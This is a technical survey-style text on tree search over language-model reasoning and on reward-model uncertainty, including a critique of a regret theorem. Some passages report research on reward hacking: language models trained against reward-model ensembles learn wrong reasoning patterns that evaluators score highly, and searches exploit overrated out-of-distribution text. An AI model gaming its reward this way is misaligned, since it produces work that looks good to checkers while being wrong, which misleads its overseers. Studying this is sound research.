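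MuZero's results suggest that an inaccurate model limits how much search helps. AlphaZero searches with the real rules of the game, while MuZero uses a trained network to predict the consequences of moves. In Go, MuZero kept improving with searches up to about a hundred times longer than those used in training. On Atari video games, its scores stopped improving at about 100 simulations per move and then declined slightly. The paper gives a less accurate model of the Atari games as the presumed reason for the difference, but does not test this separately.

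### Unlimited steps, few visits and one final answer

Searching over text differs from the bandit problem in other ways, even when the evaluations are accurate. UCB1 begins by trying every arm once, but a language model can write a practically unlimited number of next steps, so this first pass would never finish. Developers therefore limit the width of the tree. Feng and colleagues sample a fixed number of steps when they expand a node, remove duplicates and add no more to that node later.

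The bonus then explores only among the sampled steps. On Game24, a puzzle in which four given numbers must be combined into an arithmetic expression equal to 24, accuracy with AlphaZero-style search rose from 41.6% with 6 steps per node to 63.3% with 20 and 74.5% with 50. Much of the difficulty was evidently in getting a good first step into the tree, which no bonus can do. On GSM8K, going from 6 to 10 steps per node made no difference.

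Most nodes also receive too few visits for their counts to be informative. *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), gives 16 to 128 rollouts as the typical budget for mathematics. A tree with 6 possible next steps at each node already has 216 nodes at its third level, so even 128 rollouts cannot reach all of them, and mathematical solutions often run to 8 or more steps. Kocsis and Szepesvári warned that their method degenerates into plain random sampling if it rarely visits the same state twice.

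A count-based bonus is also the same for all siblings with equal visit counts. Once each child of a node has one visit, UCT adds the same amount to every score, so the next selection is greedy. A step unlike anything in the value network's training data gets the same bonus as one the network evaluates reliably. PUCT and P-UCB give siblings different bonuses, but the difference reflects the probability the language model assigns to each step.

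UCB1 is designed to keep regret low over all its pulls, but in a search usually only the final answer counts. It can therefore be better to give more pulls to the options that score closest to the current best. Domshlak and Feldman, in *To UCT, or not to UCT?*, argue on theoretical and empirical grounds that UCT is unlikely to be the best choice when a program has to deliberate and then commit to a move.

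Sequential Halving, a bandit method from 2013, suits this goal better. It divides a fixed budget into equal rounds, splits each round evenly among the remaining options, and drops the worse half after each. With 8 candidate steps and 24 simulations, it runs three rounds of 8 simulations. Each step gets one simulation in the first round, the best four get two each in the second, and the best two get four each in the last. The method needs no confidence bonus because the schedule gives every surviving option the same number of simulations.

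### Weaknesses in the guarantees

UCT's theoretical guarantee is also weaker than it looks, because it holds only after enough rounds of search. Coquelin and Munos (2007) showed in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* that the number of rounds needed can be astronomically large. They point out that UCT's score is not a true upper confidence bound inside a tree, because the distribution of rewards reaching a node changes during the search.

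One example is a chain of D decisions to stop or continue. With D = 20, stopping at once gives a reward of 0.95, stopping one step later gives 0.90, and so on down to 0. Continuing all the way gives 1. The rewards for stopping get lower along the path to the best outcome, which reduces the average reward of the branch that contains it. UCT therefore makes nearly all of its visits to the early exits.

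*Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrected an oversight in the original proof and extended the result to AlphaZero's rule. For UCT, the number of rounds before the search first finds the reward of 1 is at least a tower of exponentials whose height grows with D. For PUCT with equal priors, it is at least 2 raised to the power 2^(D − O(log D)). With D = 20 and c = 4, the paper's formula gives about 10⁷⁷ rounds. An exhaustive search of a binary tree of that depth would check only about a million paths.

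The result depends on repeated visits to the same finished paths. Orseau and Munos note that their bounds do not apply to an algorithm that never visits a finished path twice, which is possible when actions are deterministic. Text generation meets this condition because adding a given step to a given partial solution always produces the same text. A search with a frozen reward model could therefore close finished paths without losing information.

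According to *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), other researchers have objected that the original proof wrongly assumes independence between payoffs in a tree. *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) analyses a version that replaces the logarithm in the bonus with a power of the parent's visit count, as PUCT does.

UCT can still work well despite these bad cases. In Kocsis and Szepesvári's experiments on random game trees, it found the right move about as quickly as alpha-beta search, the classical method of chess programs. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) objects that worst-case results cannot explain why UCT did so well in Go with a limited number of rounds. In the bad cases, though, tree search can miss the best answer for a very long time even when every reward is correct.

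### ReSCALE: a bonus that did not prevent decline

In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) tested how a larger search budget affects AlphaZero-style search in text. They followed the set-up of Feng and colleagues, using Llama2-7B, a small language model from 2023, and first trained it on solutions to each task. To train the value network, they collected 51 different solutions to each training question and labelled each by whether its final answer was right.

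ReSCALE, which its developers compared with PUCT, uses Sequential Halving at the root. It samples the first candidates without replacement according to their probabilities, by adding Gumbel noise to each step's log probability and keeping the highest totals. After each round of simulations, it adds a multiple of each step's average value to its total and drops the lower half. The score includes no bonus for uncertainty. Below the root, ReSCALE computes a target share of visits for each step from its probability and value, then picks the step furthest below its target.

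The three budget levels differ in tree width and depth as well as the number of simulations. On GSM8K, they correspond to about 500–2,000, 6,000–8,000 and 16,000–18,000 tokens.

| Budget | PUCT, GSM8K | ReSCALE, GSM8K | PUCT, Game24 | ReSCALE, Game24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 56.0% | 55.1% | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Medium | 56.7% | 57.9% | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| Large | 53.6% | 58.4% | 82.9% | 85.3% |

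Each figure is an average over several search settings. On GSM8K, the standard deviation between settings was 0.7 to 1.2 points, so PUCT's drop of 3.1 points from the medium to the large budget clearly exceeds this variation. The drop on Game24 is only 1.4 points, little more than the variation between settings. At the large budget on GSM8K, PUCT did no better than using the same value network to choose the best of 32 independent solutions, a method that reached 53.4% with about a fifth of the tokens.

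A further experiment on GSM8K tested parts of ReSCALE separately, using 50 simulations and three random seeds. The full method reached 60.1% accuracy. Replacing Sequential Halving with PUCT at the root lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, and removing the Gumbel noise lowered it by 1.7. Much of the difference therefore comes from how the search divides its visits among the first steps.

Ugadiarov and colleagues examined the trees behind PUCT's wrong answers and found that it over-exploited a few actions, giving very few visits to potentially better ones. This imbalance grew with the budget. The example with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 shows one way this can happen. Comparing the trees behind wrong answers with those behind correct ones would strengthen the diagnosis, since a search that has settled on the right step also gives it most of the visits.

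Accuracy fell even though PUCT contains a count-based bonus meant to prevent this kind of neglect. Errors in the value network may have contributed, because a step that the network overrates early attracts more visits under PUCT, while Sequential Halving examines the descendants of competing steps before dropping any of them. But the experiment does not prove that these errors caused the fall. Both methods used the same kind of value network, and nobody measured whether the over-visited steps were overrated. The language model's priors could have concentrated the visits without any such error, and the larger trees were also wider and deeper.

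## Estimating how unsure a reward model is

Scoring the same text again with a frozen reward model adds no evidence, so the number of scorings cannot serve as the count n in UCB1's bonus. Developers who want a confidence bonus for the model's scores need another measure of evidence, which they can get by comparing several versions of the model or examining its training data.

### Epistemic and outcome uncertainty

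Suppose a partial solution leads to the right answer half the time and the reward model scores it 0.5. The score is correct, but nobody can predict whether the next completion will succeed. This is outcome uncertainty, which researchers usually call aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is doubt about whether 0.5 is the right score. More training data would reduce only the epistemic uncertainty.

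A formula separates the two. Let Y be 1 if a completion reaches the right answer and 0 if it does not. Many different settings θ of a network's weights fit the same training data, and each setting gives its own success probability, q_θ. For a yes-or-no outcome, the standard split used in *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, becomes

Var(Y) = Var_θ(q_θ) + E_θ[q_θ(1 − q_θ)]

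The first term is the epistemic part, the variance among the plausible models' predictions. The second is the outcome part, the chance variation within each model, averaged over the models.

Two partial solutions can have the same average score, 0.5, and the same total variance, 0.25, but differ in how that variance splits into epistemic and outcome parts. If every plausible model gives a solution 0.5, the epistemic part is 0 and the outcome part is 0.25. If half of the models give it 0.9 and half give it 0.1, the epistemic part is 0.16 and the outcome part is 0.09. With a yes-or-no outcome, the total variance always equals m(1 − m), where m is the average score, so a single score determines the total but not the split.

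A confidence bonus should track the epistemic part. UCB1's bonus covers the possible error in an arm's estimated mean, so an arm known to pay out half the time needs no bonus, even though each payout is unpredictable. A bonus based on total variance would treat the two partial solutions alike. It would also be larger for any candidate with a score near 0.5 than for one with a score of 0.8, because m(1 − m) is largest at m = 0.5.

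Some measures of "uncertainty" don't capture the epistemic part. For example, the variance that some reward models predict for each score captures noise in the labels. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Metrics for LLM Target-Aware Search*, Guo, Tsai and Lin distinguish between answer, correctness, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They note that it is unclear whether existing metrics capture the type a given search needs.

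### Dropout and ensembles

A large network has too many plausible weight settings to list, so practical methods sample a few. Monte Carlo dropout gets its sample from a single trained network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a layer's units at each step, which keeps the network from relying too heavily on any one unit. Developers normally turn it off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and scores the same text K times, switching off a different random set of units each time. The average of the K scores is the estimate, and their standard deviation is the uncertainty. Song and colleagues use this method in their search.

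The spread depends on the dropout rate as well as the text. Suppose dropout acts just before a linear output layer with weights wᵢ and inputs zᵢ, and scales up the surviving inputs so the average score stays the same. The variance of the score is then p/(1 − p) × Σ wᵢ²zᵢ², where p is the share of inputs switched off. Raising p from 0.01 to 0.1 more than triples the standard deviation, even though the model's trained weights stay the same. The developer therefore has to tune the rate, and *RewardUQ* tried values from 0.01 to 0.1.

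An ensemble consists of several reward models trained separately. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same data and changed only the random seed, which set the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the examples. The members give similar scores on text similar to the training data because they all fitted the same labels, but their scores can differ more on unfamiliar text, where the labels constrain them less.

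Some ensembles save compute by sharing most of the network among their members. In a LoRA ensemble, each member is a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, attached to one large network. A last-layer ensemble shares even more. The large network converts the text into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the members differ only in the small output network, or head, that turns the embedding into a score. Yu and colleagues use this design for a value model. *RewardUQ* trained 20 heads and penalised each for moving far from its random starting point, so that they would not all learn the same function.

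Ensembles trained on comparisons can also show false disagreement. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so adding 5 to every score of one member would not change its rankings but would shift it 5 points relative to the others on every text. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevents this with a training penalty that keeps each member's scores centred near zero.

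### Count-based and spread-based bonuses

Sampled scores can produce a bonus in two ways. A count-based bonus puts the number of samples, K, into UCB1's formula, giving √(2 ln t / K). A spread-based bonus multiplies the standard deviation of the scores by a chosen constant. The example below uses seven dropout passes on each of two candidate steps, with t = 10 and a constant of 1.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
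|---|---|---|
| Seven scores | 0.69, 0.69, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.71, 0.71 | 0.40, 0.45, 0.55, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Standard deviation | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| Average + count-based bonus | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Average + spread-based bonus | 0.71 | 0.93 |

The count-based bonus is 0.81 for both candidates because they had the same number of passes, even though B's scores vary widely. Adding the same bonus to both leaves the choice greedy, as it does when nodes in a tree have equal visit counts. Only the spread-based bonus differs between A and B.

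Giving some candidates more dropout passes than others would change the ranking without adding evidence about their true rewards. Suppose B is wrong and has a true reward of 0. With 700 passes instead of 7, the standard error of its average score falls from about 0.09 to 0.009, and the count-based bonus falls from 0.81 to 0.08. The average stays near 0.70, so it is as wrong as before. More pulls of a slot machine give a gambler evidence about its true payout, but more dropout passes only measure the network's average score more precisely.

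For the same reason, a spread-based bonus is not divided by √K. Each dropout pass or ensemble member represents a different plausible reward model, so the spread among them is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Extra passes only make that estimate less noisy.

### Counting similar training examples

A more meaningful n is the number of training examples that resemble the text. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, derive such a measure from the reward model's embeddings:

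U = b √(eᵀM⁻¹e), with M = λI + Σ eᵢeᵢᵀ

Here e is the embedding of the new text, and the sum covers the embeddings of all training responses. I is the identity matrix, λ is a positive constant that makes M invertible, and b sets the scale for the desired level of confidence.

A simple case shows the connection to UCB1. Suppose that λ = 1, that every embedding has length 1, and that any two embeddings point either in the same direction or at right angles. If n training examples point in the same direction as the new text, the formula reduces to

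U = b / √(n + 1)

A text that resembles 99 training examples has a U of 0.1b, and one that resembles none has a U of b. UCB1 divides by √n in the same way, but its n counts pulls instead of training examples. Visiting a text again during a search leaves U unchanged, as it should.

In a synthetic test with known rewards, Zhang and colleagues found that U tracked the gap between the reward model's scores and the true ones. But their theorem assumes an infinitely wide network, and its error bound includes a constant that the formula for U leaves out. U also depends on what the embedding captures. If the embedding doesn't capture a calculation error, the flawed step may have almost the same embedding as a sound one, and U will be low for both.

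*RewardUQ* tests a similar method, the Bayesian linear head. It has the same square-root form, but it builds the matrix from the differences between the embeddings of preferred and rejected answers, because a comparison provides evidence about those differences.

### A process reward model with a second output

*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) trains a PRM to predict how reliable its own score is. The model, BetaPRM, learns from partial solutions that another model has continued 16 times each. If the true chance of success is 0.5, the observed share of successes has a standard deviation of 0.125, so an ordinary PRM trained to match that share fits a noisy target.

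BetaPRM produces two numbers for each step: μ, the predicted chance of success, and κ, the concentration, which comes from one extra linear layer. Together they define a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each success probability between 0 and 1 is. Its standard deviation is

σ = √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1))

In this formula, κ + 1 takes the place of n. With μ = 0.7, σ is 0.10 when κ = 20 and 0.26 when κ = 2.

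Training adjusts both outputs to make the observed number of successes as probable as possible. A high κ makes the observed count more probable when μ is close to the observed share of successes, and less probable when it is not. A low κ spreads the probability over many possible counts, so no count gets a very low or very high probability. Li and colleagues add a further penalty on high κ when the prediction and the count disagree. The network thus learns to lower κ for the kinds of text on which its predictions tend to be wrong. On text unlike anything in training, κ may be wrong too.

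BetaPRM was tested on four image-reasoning benchmarks, where it was used to choose among 16 solutions to each problem. Across four base models, it beat an ordinary PRM trained on the same data by an average of 1.3 to 3.4 points. The selection rule also penalised solutions with many uncertain steps, so better values of μ may account for only part of the gain.

Li and colleagues then used σ to decide how much to generate. Their method starts with a small batch of solutions and stops once the top solution's lower confidence bound (LCB) exceeds the upper confidence bound (UCB) of every other solution. Until then, it takes whichever of the other solutions has the highest UCB, goes back to a doubtful step, and generates new continuations from there. High uncertainty therefore makes a solution more likely to get further work, but the final choice again penalises uncertainty. The method used 17%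 to 34% fewer tokens than always generating 16 solutions, and accuracy rose by 0.7 to 2.0 points.

They also ran the method with an ordinary PRM and √(μ(1 − μ)) as the uncertainty, which reflects only the total variance. Accuracy was lower in all eight comparisons, by 0.7 to 3.6 points. This supports using an uncertainty measure that captures more than the total variance, but the ordinary PRM also gave different scores, which may explain some of the difference.

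### Costs and comparative performance

The methods differ greatly in the computing resources they need. In the table, K is the number of dropout passes or ensemble members, and d is the length of the embedding.

| Method | Extra training | Work for each score |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | None if the model was trained with dropout | K passes, or one pass and K output layers if dropout acts only at the end |
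| Full ensemble | K complete reward models | K passes, with K models in memory |
| LoRA ensemble | K adapters | K passes, with one large network in memory |
| Last-layer ensemble | K small heads | One pass and K small heads |
| Embedding formula | None, but one run over the training data | One pass and about d² multiplications |
| BetaPRM | A PRM trained on success counts | One pass |

With an embedding of 4,096 numbers, d² is about 17 million, which is small compared with the billions of multiplications in one pass through a 7-billion-parameter network.

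*RewardUQ* compared four of these approaches: last-layer ensembles with 20 heads, LoRA ensembles with 8 adapters, dropout with 20 passes, and the Bayesian linear head. It trained them on three sets of human or AI preferences and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Each method gave every answer an interval of plausible rewards. A prediction counted as confident if the intervals for the two answers in a pair did not overlap. The ranking score rewarded confident correct predictions and penalised confident wrong ones.

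The Bayesian linear head ranked highest in most settings but fell behind the last-layer ensemble after training on UltraFeedback, a set of about 62,000 comparisons. The base network's size and previous training mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that keep the base network fixed did much better when that network had already been trained on 26 million comparisons. With a general-purpose network, they did worse than LoRA ensembles and dropout. Larger networks brought diminishing gains, which the paper attributes to overconfidence.

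These rankings are for ordinary answer pairs. *RewardUQ* deliberately left out downstream use, so it does not show how the methods behave on text an optimiser has selected for its high score.

### Errors that ensemble members share

Early experiments with ensembles under strong selection were encouraging. Coste and colleagues selected the best of up to 12,500 answers, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model standing in for the true reward. When a quarter of the training labels were deliberately wrong, choosing by the average score of five reward models still led to over-optimisation. Choosing by the lowest of the five scores, or by their average minus a multiple of their variance, prevented it. In this synthetic setting, the reward models disagreed about overrated answers often enough for the disagreement to be useful.

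Eisenstein and colleagues found more mixed results with human preference data. They pretrained five networks and fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models for every task and model size. The 25 were about equally accurate on familiar data, but two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half of the time about which of 16 answers was best. Models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate the same answers, so ensembles that varied the pretraining worked better than those that varied only the fine-tuning.

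Even in the more varied ensembles, all the members had learned similar errors from the preference data. Training a language model against these ensembles for factual accuracy therefore produced summaries that were too short, and training for helpfulness produced too many answers in formulaic formats.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why disagreement cannot reveal such errors. Suppose that each member's error on a text is c + uⱼ, where c is common to all members and uⱼ is particular to member j. If these parts are independent and there are J members,

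variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) × Var(u)

The common error c does not appear in the second line. Adding members averages away the individual errors but not c. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can recover c. If the true reward were 0.2 lower and the common error 0.2 higher, every member would give the same score. Detecting c requires outside evidence, such as a checked answer.

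In Afrin and Shihab's tests with real reward models, an ensemble of four reduced error only about as much as 1.5 independent models would have. If every pair of models is equally correlated, this implies a correlation of about 0.56, and even an unlimited ensemble would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent models. The effective number of independent models may be somewhat higher than these results suggest, because the test measured errors against another learned model, whose own mistakes look like errors shared by the whole ensemble. Afrin and Shihab also cite Gleave and Irving (2022), who found only a weak relationship between estimated epistemic uncertainty and actual error.

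*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. The loss from using an ensemble instead of the true reward shrinks as one over the square root of the number of members, provided the members are unbiased. If they share a bias, some loss remains however many members there are.

Training against an ensemble can lead a language model to exploit these shared errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned from the combined judgements of several evaluators. Its accuracy on GSM8K first improved and then fell, while the ensemble's reward kept rising. The model had learned patterns of wrong reasoning that most of the evaluators rated highly. Text like this gets a high average score with little spread, so a penalty for disagreement would barely lower that score.

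The labels can also introduce an error that all members of an ensemble share. A PRM learns to predict how often the model that continued the training solutions succeeded. If that model reaches the right answer from some step 80% of the time and a weaker proposer does so only 40% of the time, a PRM that has learned its labels perfectly gives the step 0.8, even though its true reward in the weaker model's search is 0.4. Every member of an ensemble trained on those labels would agree on 0.8.

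Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*. When they evaluated a PRM with continuations from a 2-billion-parameter model, its scores were too high on average, especially on a benchmark outside its training data. When the models matched, errors on familiar problems centred on zero, but errors on geometry problems withheld from training were much larger. They note that BetaPRM addresses the uncertainty from limited training but does not correct the mismatch between models.

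### A negative result in tree search

*Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* (ICLR 2026) directly tested uncertainty estimates in language-model search. It started from the familiar problem that larger searches find OOD text that the PRM overrates. Its method is called Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search, like Song and colleagues' method, but works differently. It trains a separate network, the process uncertainty model, to predict when the PRM's scores are unreliable.

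Unlike standard beam search, the method generates more continuations of partial solutions to which the uncertainty model assigns high uncertainty, on the assumption that exploring them further will resolve it.

The uncertainty model did well on held-out data similar to its training data, but using it did not improve the search. With instruction-tuned language models, which are trained to follow requests, the method only matched standard beam search. With reasoning models, which were trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, performance consistently got worse as the search used more computation.

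The paper's explanation is that search takes both the PRM and the uncertainty model outside their training data. The uncertainty model is also a learned network, so it may not recognise the unfamiliar text on which the PRM fails. Good results on held-out data are therefore weak evidence that an estimator will work during search.

The method could also fail with a perfect uncertainty model. It generates extra candidates where the PRM is least reliable, so candidates that the PRM overrates have more chances to be selected, unless the search also gains new evidence about which candidates are correct.

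## The regret theorem for optimistic scoring

Song and colleagues support their defence with two propositions. The first shows that greedy selection by a single score loses accuracy in proportion to the number of reasoning steps. The second shows that the loss can grow more slowly when the search averages several sampled scores and adds a confidence bonus. The proofs show that the improvement comes from the averaging, not the bonus, and that the averaging helps only if the average score is right even on unfamiliar text.

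### The simplified search

Both propositions describe a search that keeps one partial solution at a time. At each of T steps, the proposer writes M candidates, each one reasoning step longer than the current partial solution. The search picks one and permanently discards the rest.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| h₀ | The question, before any reasoning |
| h*ₜ | The candidate with the highest true reward at step t |
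| ĥₜ | The candidate the search picks at step t |
| R*(h) | The true reward of h |
| R_φ(h) | The score that a reward model with weights φ gives to h |
| ε | The probability that at least one candidate at a step is out-of-distribution (OOD) |
| ρ | The lowest possible chance of a wrong pick at a step with an OOD candidate |
| Δ | The smallest possible loss of final accuracy from a wrong pick |
| Kₜ | The number of sampled scores for each candidate at step t |
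| R̄ₜ(h) | The average of those scores |
| Uₜ | The bonus, √(2 ln t / Kₜ) |

The final accuracy, Acc_T, is the true reward of the last pick, ĥ_T. The regret at a step is R*(h*ₜ) − R*(ĥₜ).

### The loss from greedy selection

In Proposition 4.1, the search picks the candidate with the highest single score. The proposition assumes that every step has the same probability ε of including an OOD candidate, and that the search then picks wrongly with probability at least ρ. Without an OOD candidate it never picks wrongly. Each wrong pick lowers the final chance of success by at least Δ. The conclusion is

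E[Acc_T] ≤ R*(h₀) − T ε ρ Δ

The proof first splits the chance of a wrong pick according to whether an OOD candidate is present:

P(wrong pick) ≥ ρ × ε + 0 × (1 − ε) = ερ

Each wrong pick adds at least Δ to the loss, so the expected loss per step is at least ερΔ. Summing over T steps gives the result. With ε = 0.1, ρ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.2, the expected loss is at least 0.01 per step, or 0.1 over ten steps.

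The linear growth follows almost directly from the assumptions, which set a minimum error rate and a minimum loss per error. Song and colleagues justify the error rate by noting that, at high epistemic uncertainty, the difference between two candidates' scoring errors often exceeds the difference between their true rewards. The assumptions cannot hold for arbitrarily long solutions, because accuracy cannot fall below 0. If R*(h₀) is 0.6 in the example, at least one assumption must fail after 60 steps.

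The bound also depends on what "true reward" means for a partial solution, which the paper leaves unclear. Suppose that R* is the chance that an unguided solution succeeds, and that the proposer's next step is equally likely to be worth 0.4 or 0.8. R*(h₀) is then 0.6. A search that sees one step of each kind and picks the better one three times out of four succeeds 70% of the time. It exceeds R*(h₀) despite its mistakes, which the proposition rules out. The proposition holds if R* is the chance of success when every later pick is perfect. R*(h₀) is then 0.8, and the mistakes lower the chance of success by 0.1. The second proposition gives a lower limit on accuracy, so it holds under either meaning.

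### The loss with averaged scores

In Proposition 4.2, the search draws Kₜ sets of weights from the posterior, the distribution of weights that remain plausible given the reward model's training data. It scores every candidate with each sampled model, averages the scores, adds Uₜ and picks the highest total. The probability ε is the same as before. The new assumption is that the scores are unbiased, meaning that their expected value over the posterior equals the true reward of every candidate:

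E_φ[R̄ₜ(h)] = R*(h)

The conclusion is

E[Acc_T] ≥ R*(h₀) − 2ε Σ √(2 ln t / Kₜ) − O(1)

where the sum runs from t = 2 to T and O(1) is a quantity that stays bounded as T grows. If Kₜ grows at least in proportion to t, the total loss is of order ε√(T ln T), which grows more slowly than T.

The proof has six steps:

1. Limit the sampling error of one average. As in UCB1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a probability of at most t⁻⁴ for an error larger than Uₜ in one direction, so the probability for either direction is at most 2t⁻⁴.
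2. Extend the limit to all M candidates. The probability that at least one average is off by more than Uₜ is at most 2Mt⁻⁴.
3. Set aside the steps without an OOD candidate. The proof assumes that the loss at these steps is negligible.
4. Take a step with an OOD candidate where every average is within Uₜ of the true reward. The argument used for UCB1 then gives R*(h*ₜ) ≤ R̄ₜ(h*ₜ) + Uₜ ≤ R̄ₜ(ĥₜ) + Uₜ ≤ R*(ĥₜ) + 2Uₜ. The middle inequality holds because the search picked the candidate with the highest total. The loss is therefore at most 2Uₜ.
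5. Take a step with an OOD candidate where some average is off by more than Uₜ. The loss is at most 1, the whole range of the reward, and step 2 limits how often this happens.
6. Add the cases together. The expected loss at step t is at most ε(2Uₜ + 2Mt⁻⁴). The sum of t⁻⁴ over all t is about 1.08, so the second part adds at most about 2.2Mε in total. The first part gives the sum in the proposition.

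The proof makes an assumption in step 3 that the proposition doesn't state. Without it, the argument in step 4 would also apply to familiar text, and the main term would lose its factor of ε. At ε = 0.1, that would make the bound ten times as large.

### The bonus cancels

The bonus Uₜ depends only on t and Kₜ, which are the same for every candidate at a step, so adding it cannot change which candidate ranks highest. The same is true in a tree when visit counts are equal.

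Song and colleagues do not mention that adding Uₜ leaves the ranking by average unchanged. The middle inequality in step 4 requires only that the chosen candidate have the highest average, so greedy selection by the average satisfies the same bound. So does a pessimistic rule that subtracts Uₜ, since this also leaves the ranking unchanged. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer optimism to either alternative.

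In UCB1, the bonus matters because the arms have been pulled different numbers of times. Song and colleagues' algorithm gives some candidates extra scoring passes, so their bonuses can differ too, but the proposition does not cover that case.

### What the averaging achieves

The two propositions use different selection rules, but the first also compares candidates by one score each and assumes that a minimum rate of mistakes persists, while the second uses averages and assumes that the errors cancel out. Under the second proposition's assumptions, the gain over single scores comes entirely from averaging.

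The theorem shows that if the sampled scores are independent and centred on the true reward, a search can average enough of them to stop its losses from growing in proportion to the length of the solution. It also gives a sampling rate that is sufficient for this. In Afrin and Shihab's split between individual and shared errors, averaging removes the individual errors, and the theorem assumes there are no shared ones.

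The gain over an ordinary process reward model (PRM) may still be small. In Proposition 4.1, the greedy search's score is one random draw from the posterior, but a deployed PRM normally runs with dropout off, which approximates the average over many dropout passes. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015), which introduced Monte Carlo dropout as a measure of uncertainty, mentions earlier empirical support for this approximation. *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks* (2013) compared the single pass with the exact average over all dropout patterns, using networks small enough to compute that average, and the two performed very similarly. Large PRMs could behave differently, but averaging their dropout scores may mostly reproduce the score they already give.

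### Why the average can be wrong

The posterior describes which reward models are plausible, so its average is only a best guess about the true reward. Drawing more samples does not improve that guess. If half of the plausible models score an unfamiliar step at 0.9 and the other half score it at 0.1, the average settles near 0.5, which is wrong by 0.4 if either group is right.

A guess of 0.5 could still be right on average over many such steps if half of them are worth 0.9 and half 0.1. But the proof requires the average to be right for each candidate separately. That is least plausible on the OOD text that the theorem is meant to handle, where the sampled models disagree most.

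Measurements of actual PRMs also point to bias. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (*Know What You Don't Know*, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, one of the PRMs in Song and colleagues' experiments. They had a language model complete each partial solution many times and compared its success rate with the PRM's score. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the proposer, the mean squared error was 0.10 on MATH problems and 0.29 on problems from AIME, a harder competition that they treat as out-of-distribution. Overestimates accounted for 84% of the error on MATH and 97% on AIME.

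These figures include some random error, but Park and colleagues also grouped partial solutions with similar scores and compared each group's average score with its average success rate. The gap averaged 0.10 on MATH and 0.35 on AIME. Random errors would largely cancel within groups, so most of the gap on AIME is probably systematic. They tested ordinary scores, not dropout averages, but if the two are usually close, dropout averaging will not remove a bias this large.

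An experiment by Qiao and colleagues suggests that ensemble averages can also be too high. They weighted the members of an ensemble by estimated reliability, then shifted weight towards the members that gave lower scores. Without this shift, the scores were less accurate on MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with images, and best-of-16 accuracy fell by 0.6 to 1.1 points on four benchmarks. Those drops in best-of-16 accuracy are about as large as the variation between training runs, so they are weaker evidence than the loss of accuracy in the scores.

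### How bias restores the linear loss

The proof can be repeated without the assumption of unbiasedness, which Song and colleagues do not do. Let b(h) be the bias of a candidate, the amount by which its expected score exceeds its true reward. The averages now settle around R*(h) + b(h), and the chain of inequalities in step 4 gives

loss at step t ≤ 2Uₜ + b(ĥₜ) − b(h*ₜ)

If each candidate's bias is at most B in either direction, the loss is at most 2Uₜ + 2B. More samples shrink Uₜ but don't change B. Over T steps the extra term adds up to 2εBT, so the bound is linear in T again.

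This is only an upper limit, but a simple case shows that the linear loss can occur. Suppose a sound candidate is worth 0.6 and a flawed one 0.4, and each sampled score has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The table gives the chance of picking the sound candidate.

| Scores averaged | Both unbiased | Flawed candidate overrated by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 36% |
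| 7 | 97% | 17% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 0.02% |

Averaging nearly eliminates mistakes when the scores are unbiased, but with the bias, the expected scores are 0.6 for the sound candidate and 0.7 for the flawed one, so averaging makes the wrong pick almost certain. If such a pair appears with probability ε at every step, the search loses about 0.2ε per step no matter how large Kₜ is. A single noisy score would do better here, because the noise sometimes reverses the wrong ranking.

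If a PRM overrates every candidate by the same amount, such as 0.3, b(ĥₜ) and b(h*ₜ) cancel and the original bound holds. Park and colleagues similarly note that best-of-N and beam search depend only on the order of the scores. Their measurements of overestimation therefore contradict the theorem's assumption but do not prove that the PRM ranks candidates wrongly.

The sublinear bound also holds under a weaker condition. Suppose the difference in bias between the chosen candidate and the best one is never more than a fraction c of the difference in their true rewards, with c below 1. The loss at each step is then at most 2Uₜ / (1 − c). With c = 0.5, the bound doubles but grows at the same rate. In the example above, the bias difference is 0.3 and the true reward difference is 0.2, so the condition fails. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) uses a condition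 of this kind for bandit problems.

In *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, Bogunovic and Krause (2021) study a close counterpart to the biased case, in which a learner observes the quantity of interest plus random noise and a fixed, unknown error of at most B. The usual confidence bounds no longer hold, and regret proportional to BT is unavoidable in general. They also analyse a version with a larger bonus to allow for the error, but it requires knowing B, and its regret bound still contains a term linear in T.

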